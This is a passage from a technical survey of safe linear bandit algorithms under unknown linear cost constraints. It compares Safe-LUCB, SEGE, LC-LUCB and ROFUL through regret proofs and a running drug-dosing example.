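The general bound is weak over short runs. For τ = 0.4 and T = 10,000, it is about 11,800, which is more than the 8,700 that the clinic would lose by always using the standard combination. Over a million rounds, the bound is about 285,000, while the clinic would lose 870,000 with the standard combination.

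The bound is weak partly because the proof bounds the width of x* using only data from the exploration phase. Actions in the second phase can reduce this width further, but that isn't guaranteed, because UCB may keep playing in an uninformative direction, as it does in the example of the stuck learner. In the running example, the second phase goes much better than the bound suggests. After 1,000 rounds on the circle, if the estimates are exact, the first UCB action is (0.77, −0.64). It loses 0.10 compared with x*, whereas shortening x* to 71% of its length would lose 0.25. Playing this action also reduces the widths of nearby actions, so the learner can move closer to x*.

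Amani and colleagues left open whether the rate of T^(2/3) could be improved. For a learner that measures costs, a larger reward bonus reduces it to √T without any slack. It is less clear whether the same idea helps a learner that sees only rewards. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020), which obtains √T for a limit on a policy's average cost, notes that its algorithm does not immediately give this rate in the setting of Amani and colleagues, except in special cases. The matrix B is a likely obstacle, because playing x gives information about the direction x, while the cost of x depends on the direction Bx. If B rotates vectors by a right angle, playing x reveals almost nothing about the cost of x.

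*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) applies the same two phases to unknown rewards and costs that aren't linear, modelling them as Gaussian processes, a family of random smooth functions. The first phase lasts until the certified set contains the best safe action with high probability. Reaching that point requires positive slack, which work on safe Gaussian-process bandits typically assumes, according to Hutchinson and colleagues.

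### Estimating the slack while exploring

A learner that doesn't know the slack could use the general formula, but it might explore for much longer than it needs to. Amani and colleagues propose a heuristic called GSLUCB, which estimates the slack during the exploration phase. It works as follows:

1. The learner starts with the general formula as the planned length of the phase.
2. After each random play, it computes a lower confidence bound Δ_t on the slack.
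3. If Δ_t is positive, it puts Δ_t into the formula for known slack and takes the result as the new planned length. Otherwise it returns to the general formula.
4. It stops exploring once it has completed the planned number of rounds, and in any case after the number given by the general formula.

To find Δ_t, the learner can calculate the slack that the best safe action would have if each vector in its ellipsoid were the true one, and take the smallest value. With high probability the ellipsoid contains the true vector, so Δ_t doesn't exceed the true slack. The minimisation is hard in general, but for a finite list of actions, Amani and colleagues give a looser bound that the learner can compute. They don't prove a separate regret bound for GSLUCB, but its worst case matches the T^(2/3) rate, and in their simulations it came close to Safe-LUCB with known slack.

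Those simulations used a list of 15 actions with positive slack, which is the favourable case. On a convex set where the constraint changes the optimum, the slack is zero, so a valid lower bound on it can never be positive. For the clinic with τ = 0.4, GSLUCB would therefore explore for all 2,090 rounds and gain nothing over Safe-LUCB.

### A floor on the reward

The problem is easier if the constraint is a minimum expected reward. In Khezeli and Bitar's setting, the floor is b and the baseline action earns at least b₀, where b₀ > b. The best action x* earns at least as much as the baseline, so its reward exceeds the floor by at least b₀ − b. Because the learner knows a positive lower bound on this slack, it can certify that x* is safe after enough exploration, and the regret of safety disappears.

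Their algorithm, called SEGE for "Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation", has no separate exploration phase. In each round it first considers the greedy action, which would be best if the current estimate of θ* were correct. The learner plays this action if it meets two conditions:

- its lowest plausible reward is at least b;
- the smallest eigenvalue of V_t is at least c√t, where c is a constant chosen in advance.

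Otherwise the learner explores with the mixture

x_t = (1 − ρ)x_safe + ρu_t.

Here u_t is a random action from the edge of the action set, and x_safe is the action with the highest guaranteed reward, or the baseline if that guarantee is below b₀. On a disc of radius 1, the mixture stays above the floor if ρ is less than (b₀ − b)/(2S).

In the numerical example of Khezeli and Bitar, the baseline earns 2.24, the floor is 80% of that, and S = 1. The learner can therefore put a weight of up to 0.224 on the random action. The best action earns 2.4, which is about 0.61 above the floor.

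The bound on expected regret, of order √T log T, adds the losses from exploration rounds and greedy rounds. Each exploration round raises the smallest eigenvalue by a roughly constant amount, so keeping it above c√t takes on the order of √T exploration rounds, each with a bounded loss. In the greedy rounds, the squared error of the estimate is at most of order log t/√t. Khezeli and Bitar assume that the action set is an ellipsoid, and on such a curved set the greedy action's loss is proportional to the squared error. On a disc, for example, a learner that misjudges the best direction by a small angle ε loses only about ε²/2 of the reward measured from the centre. Summing log t/√t over the run gives √T log T. On a set with corners, the greedy action can jump from one corner to another, so this part of the proof doesn't apply.

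The safety guarantee also differs, because it covers each round separately. SEGE meets the floor in round t with probability at least 1 − δ_t. To guarantee safety over the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ, the δ_t have to add up to at most δ. Khezeli and Bitar allow this, provided δ_t doesn't shrink too fast, and in their example δ_t falls like 1/t².

Moradipari and colleagues replaced the greedy rule with UCB or Thompson sampling and extended the method to general convex sets. These rules already explore, so the smallest eigenvalue only has to be large enough to certify that x* is safe. The threshold for this eigenvalue therefore grows like log t instead of √t, and the number of rounds that use mixtures with the baseline falls from order √T to order log T. The UCB version has regret of order d√T up to logarithms, so enforcing the threshold doesn't change the rate.

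They also consider a floor on a second quantity with its own unknown vector, which looks closer to the clinic's problem. But they assume the best action does at least as well on this quantity as the baseline, which again ensures positive slack. The clinic's problem violates this assumption, because x* is more toxic than the standard combination.

Later work keeps the mixture with a baseline and extends it to several learners or several tasks. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, N learners in a network share what they observe. This reduces the regret by a factor of √N, before counting the regret due to communication, and safety adds only a lower-order term. In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, Lin and Moothedath (2026) consider many related tasks whose reward vectors lie in a common space of low dimension r. Their regret bound depends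 on r instead of d. They assume normally distributed actions, which they acknowledge is restrictive after the first phase, when the learner starts choosing actions greedily.

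## How does a larger reward bonus make up for caution about safety?

UCB gets stuck on the certified set because uncertainty raises an action's optimistic reward estimate and its cautious cost estimate by the same amount. Exploring first avoids this, but its regret is of order T^(2/3) when the slack at the optimum is zero. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm, LC-LUCB (Linear Constraint Linear UCB), has no exploration phase. It multiplies the reward bonus by a constant above 1, the inflation factor, and leaves the cost test unchanged. With the right constant, its regret is of order √T, even if the best safe action lies exactly on the limit.

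The approach follows the optimistic-pessimistic principle: the learner uses a pessimistic estimate of cost to decide which actions it may play, and an optimistic estimate of reward to choose among them. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* introduced this principle for a limit on a policy's average cost, and also introduced scaling the two confidence sets by different factors. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) applies the principle to revenue that must reach a minimum. One of its algorithms uses upper confidence bounds in the objective and lower ones in the constraints, with a fallback that is optimistic about both. LC-LUCB needs no fallback because its certified set always contains the known safe action.

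### The algorithm

In each round LC-LUCB does the following:

1. It computes the estimates of θ* and μ* from all earlier rounds.
2. It forms the certified set, which contains every available action x with P_t(x) ≤ τ, where P_t(x) is the highest plausible cost of x.
3. It plays the certified action with the highest score U_t(x).
4. It observes the reward and the cost.

The score is the usual one with a larger bonus:

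U_t(x) = ⟨x, θ̂_t⟩ + α_r β_t √(xᵀ V_t⁻¹ x).

The inflation factor α_r is at least 1, and α_r = 1 gives ordinary UCB. A second factor α_c, also at least 1, multiplies the width in the cost test. Its normal value is 1, because a larger value would only make the learner more cautious than the guarantee requires.

*Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) formulates the unconstrained algorithm as a search for the action x and reward vector θ with the largest inner product, where θ may be any vector in the confidence ellipsoid. LC-LUCB runs the same search with fewer actions and a larger ellipsoid. Maximising the inner product over θ gives the formula for U_t(x).

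Enlarging the reward bonus can't make the learner less safe, because it changes only how the learner ranks certified actions. Those actions are all within the limit as long as the cost ellipsoid contains μ*.

### Estimating cost only where it is unknown

When x0 is not the origin, its known cost leaves only the d − 1 perpendicular directions to estimate. LC-LUCB removes the known part from each measurement. For an action x_s with perpendicular part x_s⊥, the corrected measurement is

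C_s⊥ = C_s − c0⟨x_s, x0⟩/‖x0‖² = ⟨x_s⊥, μ*⟩ + noise.

The noise is the same as before, since the learner has subtracted a number it knows exactly. It then runs regularised least squares on the perpendicular parts:

V_t⊥ = λI⊥ + x_1⊥(x_1⊥)ᵀ + … + x_{t−1}⊥(x_{t−1}⊥)ᵀ,

μ̂_t⊥ = (V_t⊥)⁺ (C_1⊥x_1⊥ + … + C_{t−1}⊥x_{t−1}⊥).

Here I⊥ is the matrix that deletes the component along x0. V_t⊥ has no ordinary inverse, because it sends x0 to zero, so the formula uses the pseudo-inverse, written with a plus sign, which inverts the matrix in the perpendicular directions and ignores the remaining one. The highest plausible cost is then

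P_t(x) = c0⟨x, x0⟩/‖x0‖² + ⟨x⊥, μ̂_t⊥⟩ + α_c β_t⊥ √((x⊥)ᵀ (V_t⊥)⁺ x⊥),

where β_t⊥ is the radius β_t with d − 1 in place of d. If x0 is the origin, there is no known direction. In that case x⊥ is x itself, the first term disappears, β_t⊥ is β_t, and the test is the general one.

The clinic that starts from (0.45, 0) knows that this dose has a toxicity of 0.36. If it plays (0.45, 0.03), it measures a toxicity of 0.378 plus noise. Subtracting 0.36 leaves 0.018 plus noise, which measures only the toxicity added by 0.03 units of drug B.

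Pacchiano and colleagues instead estimate θ* in all d directions and use the known reward r0 only to set the inflation factor.

### The stuck learner again

In the running example, the inflation factor is 1 + 2/0.4 = 6, by a formula derived below. The earlier learner has played (0.3, 0) a hundred times and estimates (0.9, 0) for reward and (0.72, 0) for cost. Ordinary UCB keeps raising the dose of drug A, which yields 1.25 units of score per unit of room below the limit. With the larger bonus, drug B yields 6 units of score for the same room.

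For any certified action the width is at most 0.4 − 0.72x₁, so the new score is at most

0.9x₁ + 6(0.4 − 0.72x₁) = 2.4 − 3.42x₁.

The score now falls as x₁ rises. The learner's next action is (−0.78, 0.63) or (−0.78, −0.63), which tie because the learner knows nothing about drug B. It is confident that cutting drug A lowers toxicity, so it cuts drug A sharply, which leaves room under the toxicity limit for a large change in drug B. Both actions are safe, with true costs of −0.25 and −1.00.

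This gets the learner out of the trap at once, but in that round it loses 1.65 compared with x*, nearly twice what the standard combination would lose. Any factor above 1.25 would have turned the learner towards drug B at this point. The factor is 6 because it comes from a proof that has to cover every possible situation.

### Why the larger bonus is enough

The central lemma concerns the regret of safety, the part of the loss that appears when x* lies outside the certified set. Suppose both confidence ellipsoids contain the true vectors and the action set is star-convex around x0. Write r* for the reward of x*. The lemma states that U_t(x_t) ≥ r* in every round, so that the regret of safety is never positive, provided that

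(1 + α_c)(1 − r0) ≤ (τ − c0)(α_r − 1).

If x* is in the certified set, the usual argument for UCB applies.

Now suppose x* is outside the certified set. Its highest plausible cost exceeds τ, although its true cost doesn't. The proof replaces x* with a nearby action that the learner could have played. Move from x* towards the safe action until the result passes the test:

x̃ = γx* + (1 − γ)x0, with γ as large as possible.

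Star-convexity guarantees that x̃ is in the action set. The learner never computes x̃, since it doesn't know x*. But x̃ is certified, so x_t scores at least as high as x̃, and it is enough to show that U_t(x̃) ≥ r*.

How much of x* survives depends on its highest plausible cost. The safe action has no perpendicular part, so the perpendicular part of x̃ is γ times that of x*, and its cost width shrinks by the same factor. Therefore

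P_t(x̃) = γP_t(x*) + (1 − γ)c0.

At the largest possible γ this equals τ, which gives

γ = (τ − c0) / (P_t(x*) − c0).

Let w be the cost width of x* before scaling by α_c. The estimated cost of x* is at most w above its true cost, the test adds another α_c w, and the true cost is at most τ. So P_t(x*) ≤ τ + (1 + α_c)w, and

γ ≥ (τ − c0) / (τ − c0 + (1 + α_c)w).

This is the bound on the shrinkage. The learner keeps most of x* when w is small compared with the safety margin.

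The next step compares rewards. Let Δ = r* − r0 be the amount by which x* beats the safe action. The true reward of x̃ is r* − (1 − γ)Δ. Its estimated reward may be too low by one reward width, and the bonus adds α_r widths, so its score is at least

r* − (1 − γ)Δ + (α_r − 1) × (reward width of x̃).

The reward width of x̃ is at least its cost width, γw, because knowing one component of μ* never makes the learner less certain. The reward width uses the length √(xᵀ V_t⁻¹ x), which is the largest value of ⟨x, v⟩/√(vᵀ V_t v) over all vectors v. The cost width uses the largest value of the same ratio over only those v perpendicular to x0. A maximum over fewer vectors can't be larger, and β_t⊥ is no larger than β_t, so the cost width can't exceed the reward width.

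The score of x̃ is therefore at least r* if

γ(α_r − 1)w ≥ (1 − γ)Δ.

The bound on the shrinkage implies that (1 − γ)/γ is at most (1 + α_c)w/(τ − c0). It is then enough that

(α_r − 1)w ≥ (1 + α_c)wΔ/(τ − c0).

The width w cancels, leaving (τ − c0)(α_r − 1) ≥ (1 + α_c)Δ. This follows from the condition in the lemma because no reward exceeds 1, so Δ ≤ 1 − r0.

### Where the factor of 6 comes from

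With α_c = 1, the smallest inflation factor that satisfies the lemma is

α_r = 1 + 2(1 − r0)/(τ − c0).

In the clinic example, after 1,000 plays on the circle of radius 0.4 and with exact estimates, γ is 0.71. The shortened action has a reward of 0.617, which is 0.253 less than that of x*. An ordinary bonus adds only 0.117, for a score of 0.73, which is below the 0.870 required for the proof. A bonus six times as large adds 0.70 and raises the score to 1.32.

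A factor of about 2.2 would have been enough here. The estimates are exact, so the bonus only has to make up for the width in the cost test, which requires a factor of Δ/(τ − c0) = 0.870/0.4. If the estimates are as unfavourable as the ellipsoids permit, with the cost of x* overestimated and the reward of x̃ underestimated by a full width each, the required factor is 1 + 2(0.870)/0.4 = 5.35. The factor is 6 rather than 5.35 because the learner doesn't know the reward of x* and has to allow for the maximum of 1.

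Enlarging both confidence sets by the same factor α would not work for the clinic. The condition would become

(α − 1)/(α + 1) ≥ (1 − r0)/(τ − c0),

and the left side is always below 1, while the right side is 2.5. Hence the name asymmetric scaling: only the reward set grows.

The earlier condition in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* does not multiply by 1 − r0, so it does not depend on the safe action's reward. The earlier and newer conditions require the same factor for the standard combination, where r0 = 0. For the clinic that starts from (0.45, 0) with a margin of 0.04, the earlier condition requires a factor of 51 and the newer one requires 28.5.

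If the learner doesn't know r0 and c0, it estimates them by playing x0 and uses the estimates in the ratio. The true margin may be only two-thirds of the estimated one, so the learner needs a somewhat larger factor to be sure of meeting the condition. It also can't use the shortcut for the known direction and has to estimate μ* in full.

### From the lemma to a regret bound

The rest of the proof follows the one for ordinary UCB. Because U_t(x_t) ≥ r*, the loss in round t is at most the amount by which the score of x_t exceeds its true reward. The estimate may be too high by one width, and the bonus adds α_r widths, so

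⟨x* − x_t, θ*⟩ ≤ (α_r + 1) β_t √(x_tᵀ V_t⁻¹ x_t).

For actions of length at most 1 and λ ≥ 1, the elliptical potential lemma then gives

Reg(T) ≤ (α_r + 1) β_T √( 2dT · log(1 + T/(λd)) ).

Substituting the inflation factor gives regret of order

(1 + (1 − r0)/(τ − c0)) · d√T,

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the regret of the unconstrained problem and the second is the extra regret due to the constraint. The printed theorem of Pacchiano and colleagues has α_r where this derivation has α_r + 1. Their theorem for average cost has α_r + 1, which is correct in both cases.

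For the clinic, the bound is 3.5 times the unconstrained bound. Over 10,000 rounds it is about 6,200, compared with 11,800 for Safe-LUCB and 8,700 for always playing the standard combination. Over a million rounds it is about 81,500, compared with 285,000 for Safe-LUCB.

The bound depends on which safe action the learner starts from:

| Known safe action | r0 | Margin | Inflation factor | Bound, T = 10,000 | Bound, T = 1,000,000 |
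|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the standard combination | 0 | 0.4 | 6 | 6,200 | 81,500 |
| (0, −0.5), less B | 0 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 4,300 | 56,500 |
| (0.45, 0), more A | 0.45 | 0.04 | 28.5 | 26,300 | 343,000 |

The third action has by far the highest reward, but it is so close to the limit that its bound is the worst. Over 10,000 rounds the bound is useless, because repeating (0.45, 0) would lose only 4,200. A clinic that knew the costs of all three actions should base the algorithm on (0, −0.5), which has the lowest ratio of (1 − r0) to (τ − c0). The theorem of Pacchiano and colleagues implies that learning becomes easier as this ratio shrinks, although they write the opposite in one place.

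Each step of the proof compares actions available in the same round, so the proof also holds when the action set changes from round to round, as long as each set contains x0 and is star-convex around it.

### Why no slack is needed

Safe-LUCB has to make the width of x* small before it starts to optimise, because that width enters its regret directly. In LC-LUCB the width cancels. When the learner knows little about x*, it has to shorten x* a lot and loses much of the reward, but the bonus on the shortened action is large for the same reason. Both the loss and the bonus shrink as the learner finds out more. The proof never requires x* to pass the cost test, and with zero slack x* is never expected to pass it.

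While x* is still uncertain, the learner may play the shortened action, which gives information about x* because it is a step towards it. If the learner plays another action, that action's score is at least r*, so either its reward is close to r* or its width is large. The elliptical potential lemma limits how often the width can be large, so the learner doesn't need a separate exploration phase.

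Zhang and colleagues use the construction from the proof to choose actions. Their algorithm picks an optimistic target, then moves in a straight line from the safe action towards it and plays the last point that passes the cost test. LC-LUCB searches the whole certified set for the action with the highest score, so it doesn't need a target.

The argument requires the action set to contain the whole segment between x0 and x*. If the segment had a gap, the certified point nearest to x* might be far away, and then no bonus of order w could make up for the difference in reward.

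### The bonus makes up for uncertainty about cost

Uncertainty about cost forces the learner to keep a safety margin, and LC-LUCB compensates by enlarging the bonus for reward uncertainty. This works because the learner measures reward and cost on the same actions, so both confidence widths come from the same data and the proof can use one in place of the other.

The proof also assumes that rewards and costs are equally noisy, so that their ellipsoids are on the same scale. If the clinic's toxicity signal were a yes-or-no answer, with σ = 0.5, while its reward signal kept σ = 0.1, the cost ellipsoid would have a radius of 3.63 in round 10,000 and the reward ellipsoid a radius of 1.53. The part of the inflation factor above 1 would have to grow in the same proportion, from 5 to about 12, making the factor about 13.

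For rewards and costs that aren't linear, Pacchiano and colleagues add the cost uncertainty to the score directly. Their limit in that case applies to a policy's average cost. The score of a policy is its highest plausible reward plus

(1 − r0)/(τ − c0) × (its highest plausible cost − its lowest plausible cost).

The factor of 2 has disappeared because the difference between the highest and lowest plausible costs is already two widths. Each policy's bonus is proportional to how uncertain the learner still is about its cost, and the ratio from the linear bound converts that uncertainty into units of reward.

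### Several limits at once

A treatment usually has more than one side effect. Suppose there are m costs, each with its own unknown vector and limit τ_i, and the learner measures all of them in every round. The safe action has known costs c0^(i), each below its limit. LC-LUCB runs one cost test for each limit and certifies only the actions that pass them all, while the score stays the same.

Only the bound on the shrinkage needs a new argument. The shortened action x̃ now has to pass m tests, so γ is determined by the strictest of them. All the costs come from the same actions, so x* has the same width w in every test. The lower bound on γ for a single limit increases with that limit's margin. The smallest margin,

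M = min over i of (τ_i − c0^(i)),

therefore gives a bound that holds for all the tests:

γ ≥ M / (M + (1 + α_c)w).

The rest of the proof carries over with M in place of τ − c0, so the inflation factor becomes 1 + 2(1 − r0)/M and the regret bound changes accordingly. The number of limits, m, affects the bound only through the confidence level. The guarantee now needs m + 1 ellipsoids to hold at once, so each must have a smaller chance of failure. This adds a term of order log m inside the square root in β_t.

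Suppose drug B also controls a symptom, and the clinic may not let that symptom worsen by more than 0.25. This adds a second constraint with cost vector (0, −1) and limit 0.25, and the best safe action becomes (0.69, −0.25). The standard combination has margins of 0.4 and 0.25 on the two constraints. The inflation factor depends on the smaller margin, so it rises from 6 to 9.

The learner has to use the smallest margin across all the limits, even if the limit with that margin makes no difference to the best safe action. For example, if there were a third side effect that neither drug influences, and the standard combination were only 0.05 below its limit, the factor would rise to 41. The clinic would then explore much more aggressively because of a limit that none of its actions could break.

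### A factor that never comes down

LC-LUCB applies the same inflation factor in every round and direction, even when the learner no longer needs it. If the clinic's limit is raised to 0.9, the best safe action is (1, 0), with a slack of 0.1. Once the learner has certified that action as safe, ordinary UCB incurs no regret from the safety constraint, so a factor of 1 is enough. LC-LUCB still uses a factor of 1 + 2/0.9 ≈ 3.2, and its regret bound remains about twice the unconstrained one.

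Hutchinson and colleagues group algorithms of this kind as GenOP, a generic UCB method that chooses actions from the certified set and expands the reward confidence set by a fixed constant. They find that an algorithm without the fixed constant does better when the constraint is less restrictive. This algorithm decides which direction to take from the safe action separately from how far to go, while LC-LUCB decides both together.

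## Can the learner choose a direction first and a safe distance second?

Hutchinson and colleagues argue that the learner's main problem is choosing a direction, because the best action in any direction is the farthest safe one. Suppose the safe action is the origin and x has a positive reward. If 1.2x is also available and safe, its reward is 20% higher, so x can't be the best safe action. Once the learner knows the right direction, it only has to find out how far it can safely go.

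In the running example, the clinic's choice comes down to an angle:

| Direction from the standard combination | Farthest safe distance | Reward there |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6), more of both drugs | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| (1, 0), more A only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.966, −0.259), more A and slightly less B | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| (0.870, −0.493), the direction of x* | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| (0.5, −0.866), some more A and much less B | 1.00 | 0.50 |

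For each direction, the learner doesn't know the reward per unit of distance, which depends on θ*, or the farthest safe distance, which depends on μ*. In a linear bandit without a safety constraint, only the reward is unknown.

This section's formulas put the safe action at the origin, so τ is also the safety margin. If the safe action x0 is elsewhere but the learner knows its cost c0, the learner can measure all actions and costs from x0, and the limit becomes τ − c0.

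### ROFUL

Hutchinson and colleagues call their algorithm ROFUL, for "Restrained Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty for Linear bandits". Write w_t(x) = β_t √(xᵀ V_t⁻¹ x) for the confidence width of x. In each round the learner does the following:

1. It forms the optimistic set, which contains every available action whose lowest plausible cost, ⟨x, μ̂_t⟩ − w_t(x), is at most τ.
2. It finds the action x̃_t in this set with the highest ordinary UCB score, ⟨x, θ̂_t⟩ + w_t(x). This action is the target, and it may be unsafe.
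3. It finds the largest fraction γ_t, up to 1, for which γ_t x̃_t is certainly safe. An action counts as safe if it passes the usual cost test or if its length is at most τ/S.
4. It plays x_t = γ_t x̃_t and observes the reward and the cost.

With high probability, the optimistic set contains every safe action, including x*. The learner can therefore aim at x* even when it can't certify that x* is safe, and it doesn't need to inflate the reward bonus.

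After a hundred plays of (0.3, 0), the stuck learner knows a lot about drug A and nothing about drug B. The optimistic set is the whole disc, because even (1, 0) could cost as little as 0.27. The actions (0.58, 0.81) and (0.58, −0.81) tie for the highest score. The learner may go 40% of the way to either, so it plays (0.23, 0.33) or (0.23, −0.33) and starts to learn about drug B. It loses 0.64 in that round compared with x*, whereas LC-LUCB lost 1.65 in the same situation.

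The learner could instead play the certified action nearest to the target. *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2024) explains that scaling is better because it keeps the target's direction, so the learner collects data about the constraint where it needs them. The paper studies a problem with the same kind of constraint, but an adversary picks a new convex loss function in every round and reveals it after the learner acts. Like Safe-LUCB, earlier algorithms for that problem explored first and had regret of order T^(2/3). Choosing an optimistic target and scaling it back reduces this to order d√T.

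Gangrade and Saligrama also scale back a target, but they draw it by random sampling.

### Why the scaling factor approaches 1

The argument resembles the shrinkage lemma for LC-LUCB, but it starts from the target instead of x*. The target belongs to the optimistic set, so its lowest plausible cost is at most τ and its highest is at most τ + 2w_t(x̃_t). The learner can therefore always use

γ_t ≥ τ / (τ + 2w_t(x̃_t)).

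This bound involves the width of the target, which the learner doesn't play. But γ_t w_t(x̃_t) is the width of x_t, the action it does play. Multiplying out and rearranging gives

γ_t ≥ 1 − 2w_t(x_t)/τ.

The elliptical potential lemma therefore implies that γ_t is close to 1 in most rounds of a long run. γ_t never falls below τ/S, because the learner can always play an action of that length.

In the earlier example, after the 1,000 plays on the circle of radius 0.4 and with exact estimates, the target is (0.95, −0.32). Its true cost is 0.56 and its highest plausible cost is 0.73, so the scaling factor is 0.4/0.73, or 0.55. If the target's width fell from 0.16 to 0.05, the factor would rise to 0.80.

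### The regret bound

The loss in a round has two parts:

⟨x* − x_t, θ*⟩ = ⟨x* − x̃_t, θ*⟩ + ⟨x̃_t − x_t, θ*⟩.

The first term compares x* with the target. Since x* is in the optimistic set, the target's score is at least the reward of x*, and the usual UCB argument bounds this term by 2w_t(x̃_t). The second term is the reward lost by scaling back, which equals (1 − γ_t) times the target's reward. The target's reward is at most ‖θ*‖.

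Let S_θ and S_μ be separate known bounds on the lengths of θ* and μ*. The width of the target is w_t(x_t)/γ_t, which is at most (S_μ/τ) w_t(x_t). Together with the bound on 1 − γ_t, this gives

⟨x* − x_t, θ*⟩ ≤ 2 (‖θ*‖ + S_μ)/τ · w_t(x_t).

Summing over rounds with the elliptical potential lemma gives the theorem of Hutchinson and colleagues:

Reg(T) ≤ 2 (‖θ*‖ + S_μ)/τ · β_T √( 2dT · log(1 + T/(λd)) ).

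The order is d√T/τ, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem also holds if the action set and the limit change from round to round.

In the example with 1,000 plays, the target's reward is 0.08 higher than that of x*, which is possible because the target is unsafe. Scaling back lowers the reward by 0.43, so the learner earns 0.35 less than x* would in that round.

### Comparison with a fixed inflation factor

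GenOP is the generic method with a fixed inflation factor. Hutchinson and colleagues prove that a factor of 1 + 2S_θ/τ is enough when the safe action is the origin. GenOP's regret bound has the same form as ROFUL's, but its leading constant is 2 + 2S_θ/τ instead of 2(‖θ*‖ + S_μ)/τ.

| What the clinic knows about θ* | Leading constant for ROFUL | Leading constant for GenOP |
|---|---|---|
| Its length is at most 1 | 10 | 7 |
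| Its length is at most 3 | 10 | 17 |

The true length of θ* is 1 in both rows. GenOP has to fix its inflation factor in advance, so it has to allow for the largest reward consistent with what the clinic knows. ROFUL's constant depends on the true length, which the learner doesn't need to know. A looser bound on θ* also raises β_t for both algorithms. Over a million rounds, the full bounds are about 116,000 for ROFUL and 81,500 for GenOP in the first row, and about 261,000 for ROFUL and 444,000 for GenOP in the second.

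ROFUL has the smaller bound when

S_θ − ‖θ*‖ > S_μ − τ.

The left side is the amount by which the learner overestimates the length of θ*. The right side is the distance between the limit and the highest cost that the learner initially considers possible. In the clinic example the right side is 0.6, so ROFUL has the smaller bound if S_θ is above 1.6. With a limit of 0.9, S_θ would only have to exceed 1.1. If the learner knows the length of θ* exactly, the left side is 0. The right side is never negative, because the theorem assumes that τ is at most S_μ, so in that case ROFUL's bound is never smaller.

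The constant of 10 is loose for long runs because the proof divides by the smallest possible scaling factor, 0.4, in every round. As γ_t approaches 1, the multiple of w_t(x_t) that bounds the loss falls from 10 towards 2 + 2‖θ*‖/τ = 7, which is GenOP's constant when S_θ is exact.

The algorithm with the smaller multiple doesn't always lose less in a given round. With the data from the 1,000 plays, GenOP chooses (0.77, −0.64) and loses 0.10, while ROFUL plays (0.52, −0.18) and loses 0.35. GenOP allows for its uncertainty by cutting drug B further, so it can still go to the edge of the disc. ROFUL has already fixed its direction and can only shorten its step. On an action set with only a few separate directions, GenOP couldn't adjust its direction slightly either and would lose this advantage.

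### When one direction is clearly the best

Hutchinson and colleagues define the reward gap Δ as the difference between the reward of x* and the highest reward of any safe action in another direction. Regret can grow more slowly if Δ is positive. On the full disc Δ is zero, because directions very close to that of x* are almost as good.

Suppose instead that the clinic's protocol allows only three kinds of change: raising A alone, lowering B alone, or raising A and lowering B in the proportions of x*. The best safe actions in these directions have rewards of 0.5, 0 and 0.87, so the reward gap Δ is 0.37. Safe-LUCB's faster rate requires positive slack at the optimum, which is still zero here, but Δ doesn't depend on how close x* is to the limit.

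With a positive gap, ROFUL rarely chooses a wrong direction. To prove this, Hutchinson and colleagues compare x* with the farthest truly safe action in the direction that the learner played. The difference in reward is zero if the direction is right and at least Δ if it is wrong. They also show that it is at most (4S/τ) w_t(x_t), where S is the larger of S_θ and S_μ. A wrong direction therefore requires a width of at least τΔ/(4S). The elliptical potential argument bounds the sum of squared widths, which limits the number of such rounds to

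32S² β_T² d · log(1 + T/(λd)) / (τ²Δ²).

This bound is of order d² log²T/(τ²Δ²), which is polylogarithmic in T, meaning it grows no faster than a power of log T.

For the clinic with three directions, the bound is about 99,000 wrong choices of direction in a million rounds. For 10,000 rounds it is 58,000, which is no restriction because it exceeds the number of rounds. The same argument works for GenOP, but its bound is always larger, by 44% in this example.

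### PD-ROFUL

Hutchinson and colleagues use this result in a two-phase algorithm called PD-ROFUL (PD for "problem-dependent"). Let B̄ be the bound on the number of wrong choices. The learner plays ROFUL until it has chosen some direction more than B̄ times. That direction must be the right one, since the learner chooses wrong directions at most B̄ times in total. This phase lasts at most 2B̄ + 1 rounds. The learner then restarts ROFUL and plays only in the chosen direction, so it only has to decide how far to go.

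The regret is of order

d²/(τ²Δ) + √T/τ,

up to logarithmic factors. The √T term no longer depends on d, because the second phase is a one-dimensional problem.

The gain appears only in very long runs. For the clinic with three directions, PD-ROFUL's bound over a million rounds is about 123,000, slightly worse than plain ROFUL's 116,000. Over 100 million rounds, it is about 960,000, compared with 1.4 million for plain ROFUL. In their simulation of PD-ROFUL, Hutchinson and colleagues raised the limit and tightened the bound S so that the first phase would end before the run did.

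PD-ROFUL also needs to know Δ, which it uses to calculate B̄. A lower bound on Δ is enough, but it makes the first phase longer. If the learner overestimates Δ, it may end the first phase too early, commit to a wrong direction and lose at least the true gap in every remaining round. A clinic that doesn't know θ* or μ* has no obvious way to know the gap between its directions. Plain ROFUL doesn't need to know Δ, but the theorem that removes d from the √T term covers only the two-phase version.

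Knowing the right direction doesn't remove the √T term. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) gives an example with a single direction. The learner chooses a number x between 0 and 1, earns x, and must keep ax at or below 1/4. The unknown a is either slightly above or slightly below 1/2. If the two possible values differ by about 1/√T, the learner can't reliably tell them apart within T rounds, so to be safe it must act as if the larger were true. If the smaller is true, it loses on the order of 1/√T in each round, or √T in total.

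### Finitely many directions

When the action set has only k directions, the learner can reduce the dependence on d without a reward gap. The set then consists of k segments that start at the safe action. Hutchinson and colleagues designed Safe-PE, for "Safe Phased Elimination", for this case. It works in phases of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds, and keeps a list of directions that could still be the best. In each phase it does the following:

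1. In every round, it looks at the farthest certified action in each remaining direction and plays the one with the largest confidence width, whatever its reward.
2. At the end of the phase, it estimates θ* and μ* from that phase's data alone.
3. It drops the directions whose estimated rewards are too low.
4. It uses the new cost estimate to extend the certified distance in the remaining directions where it can.

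The method adapts an algorithm for bandits without a safety constraint. That algorithm, from *Spectral bandits* (Kocák, Munos, Kveton and colleagues, 2020), eliminates individual actions and has regret of order √(dT).

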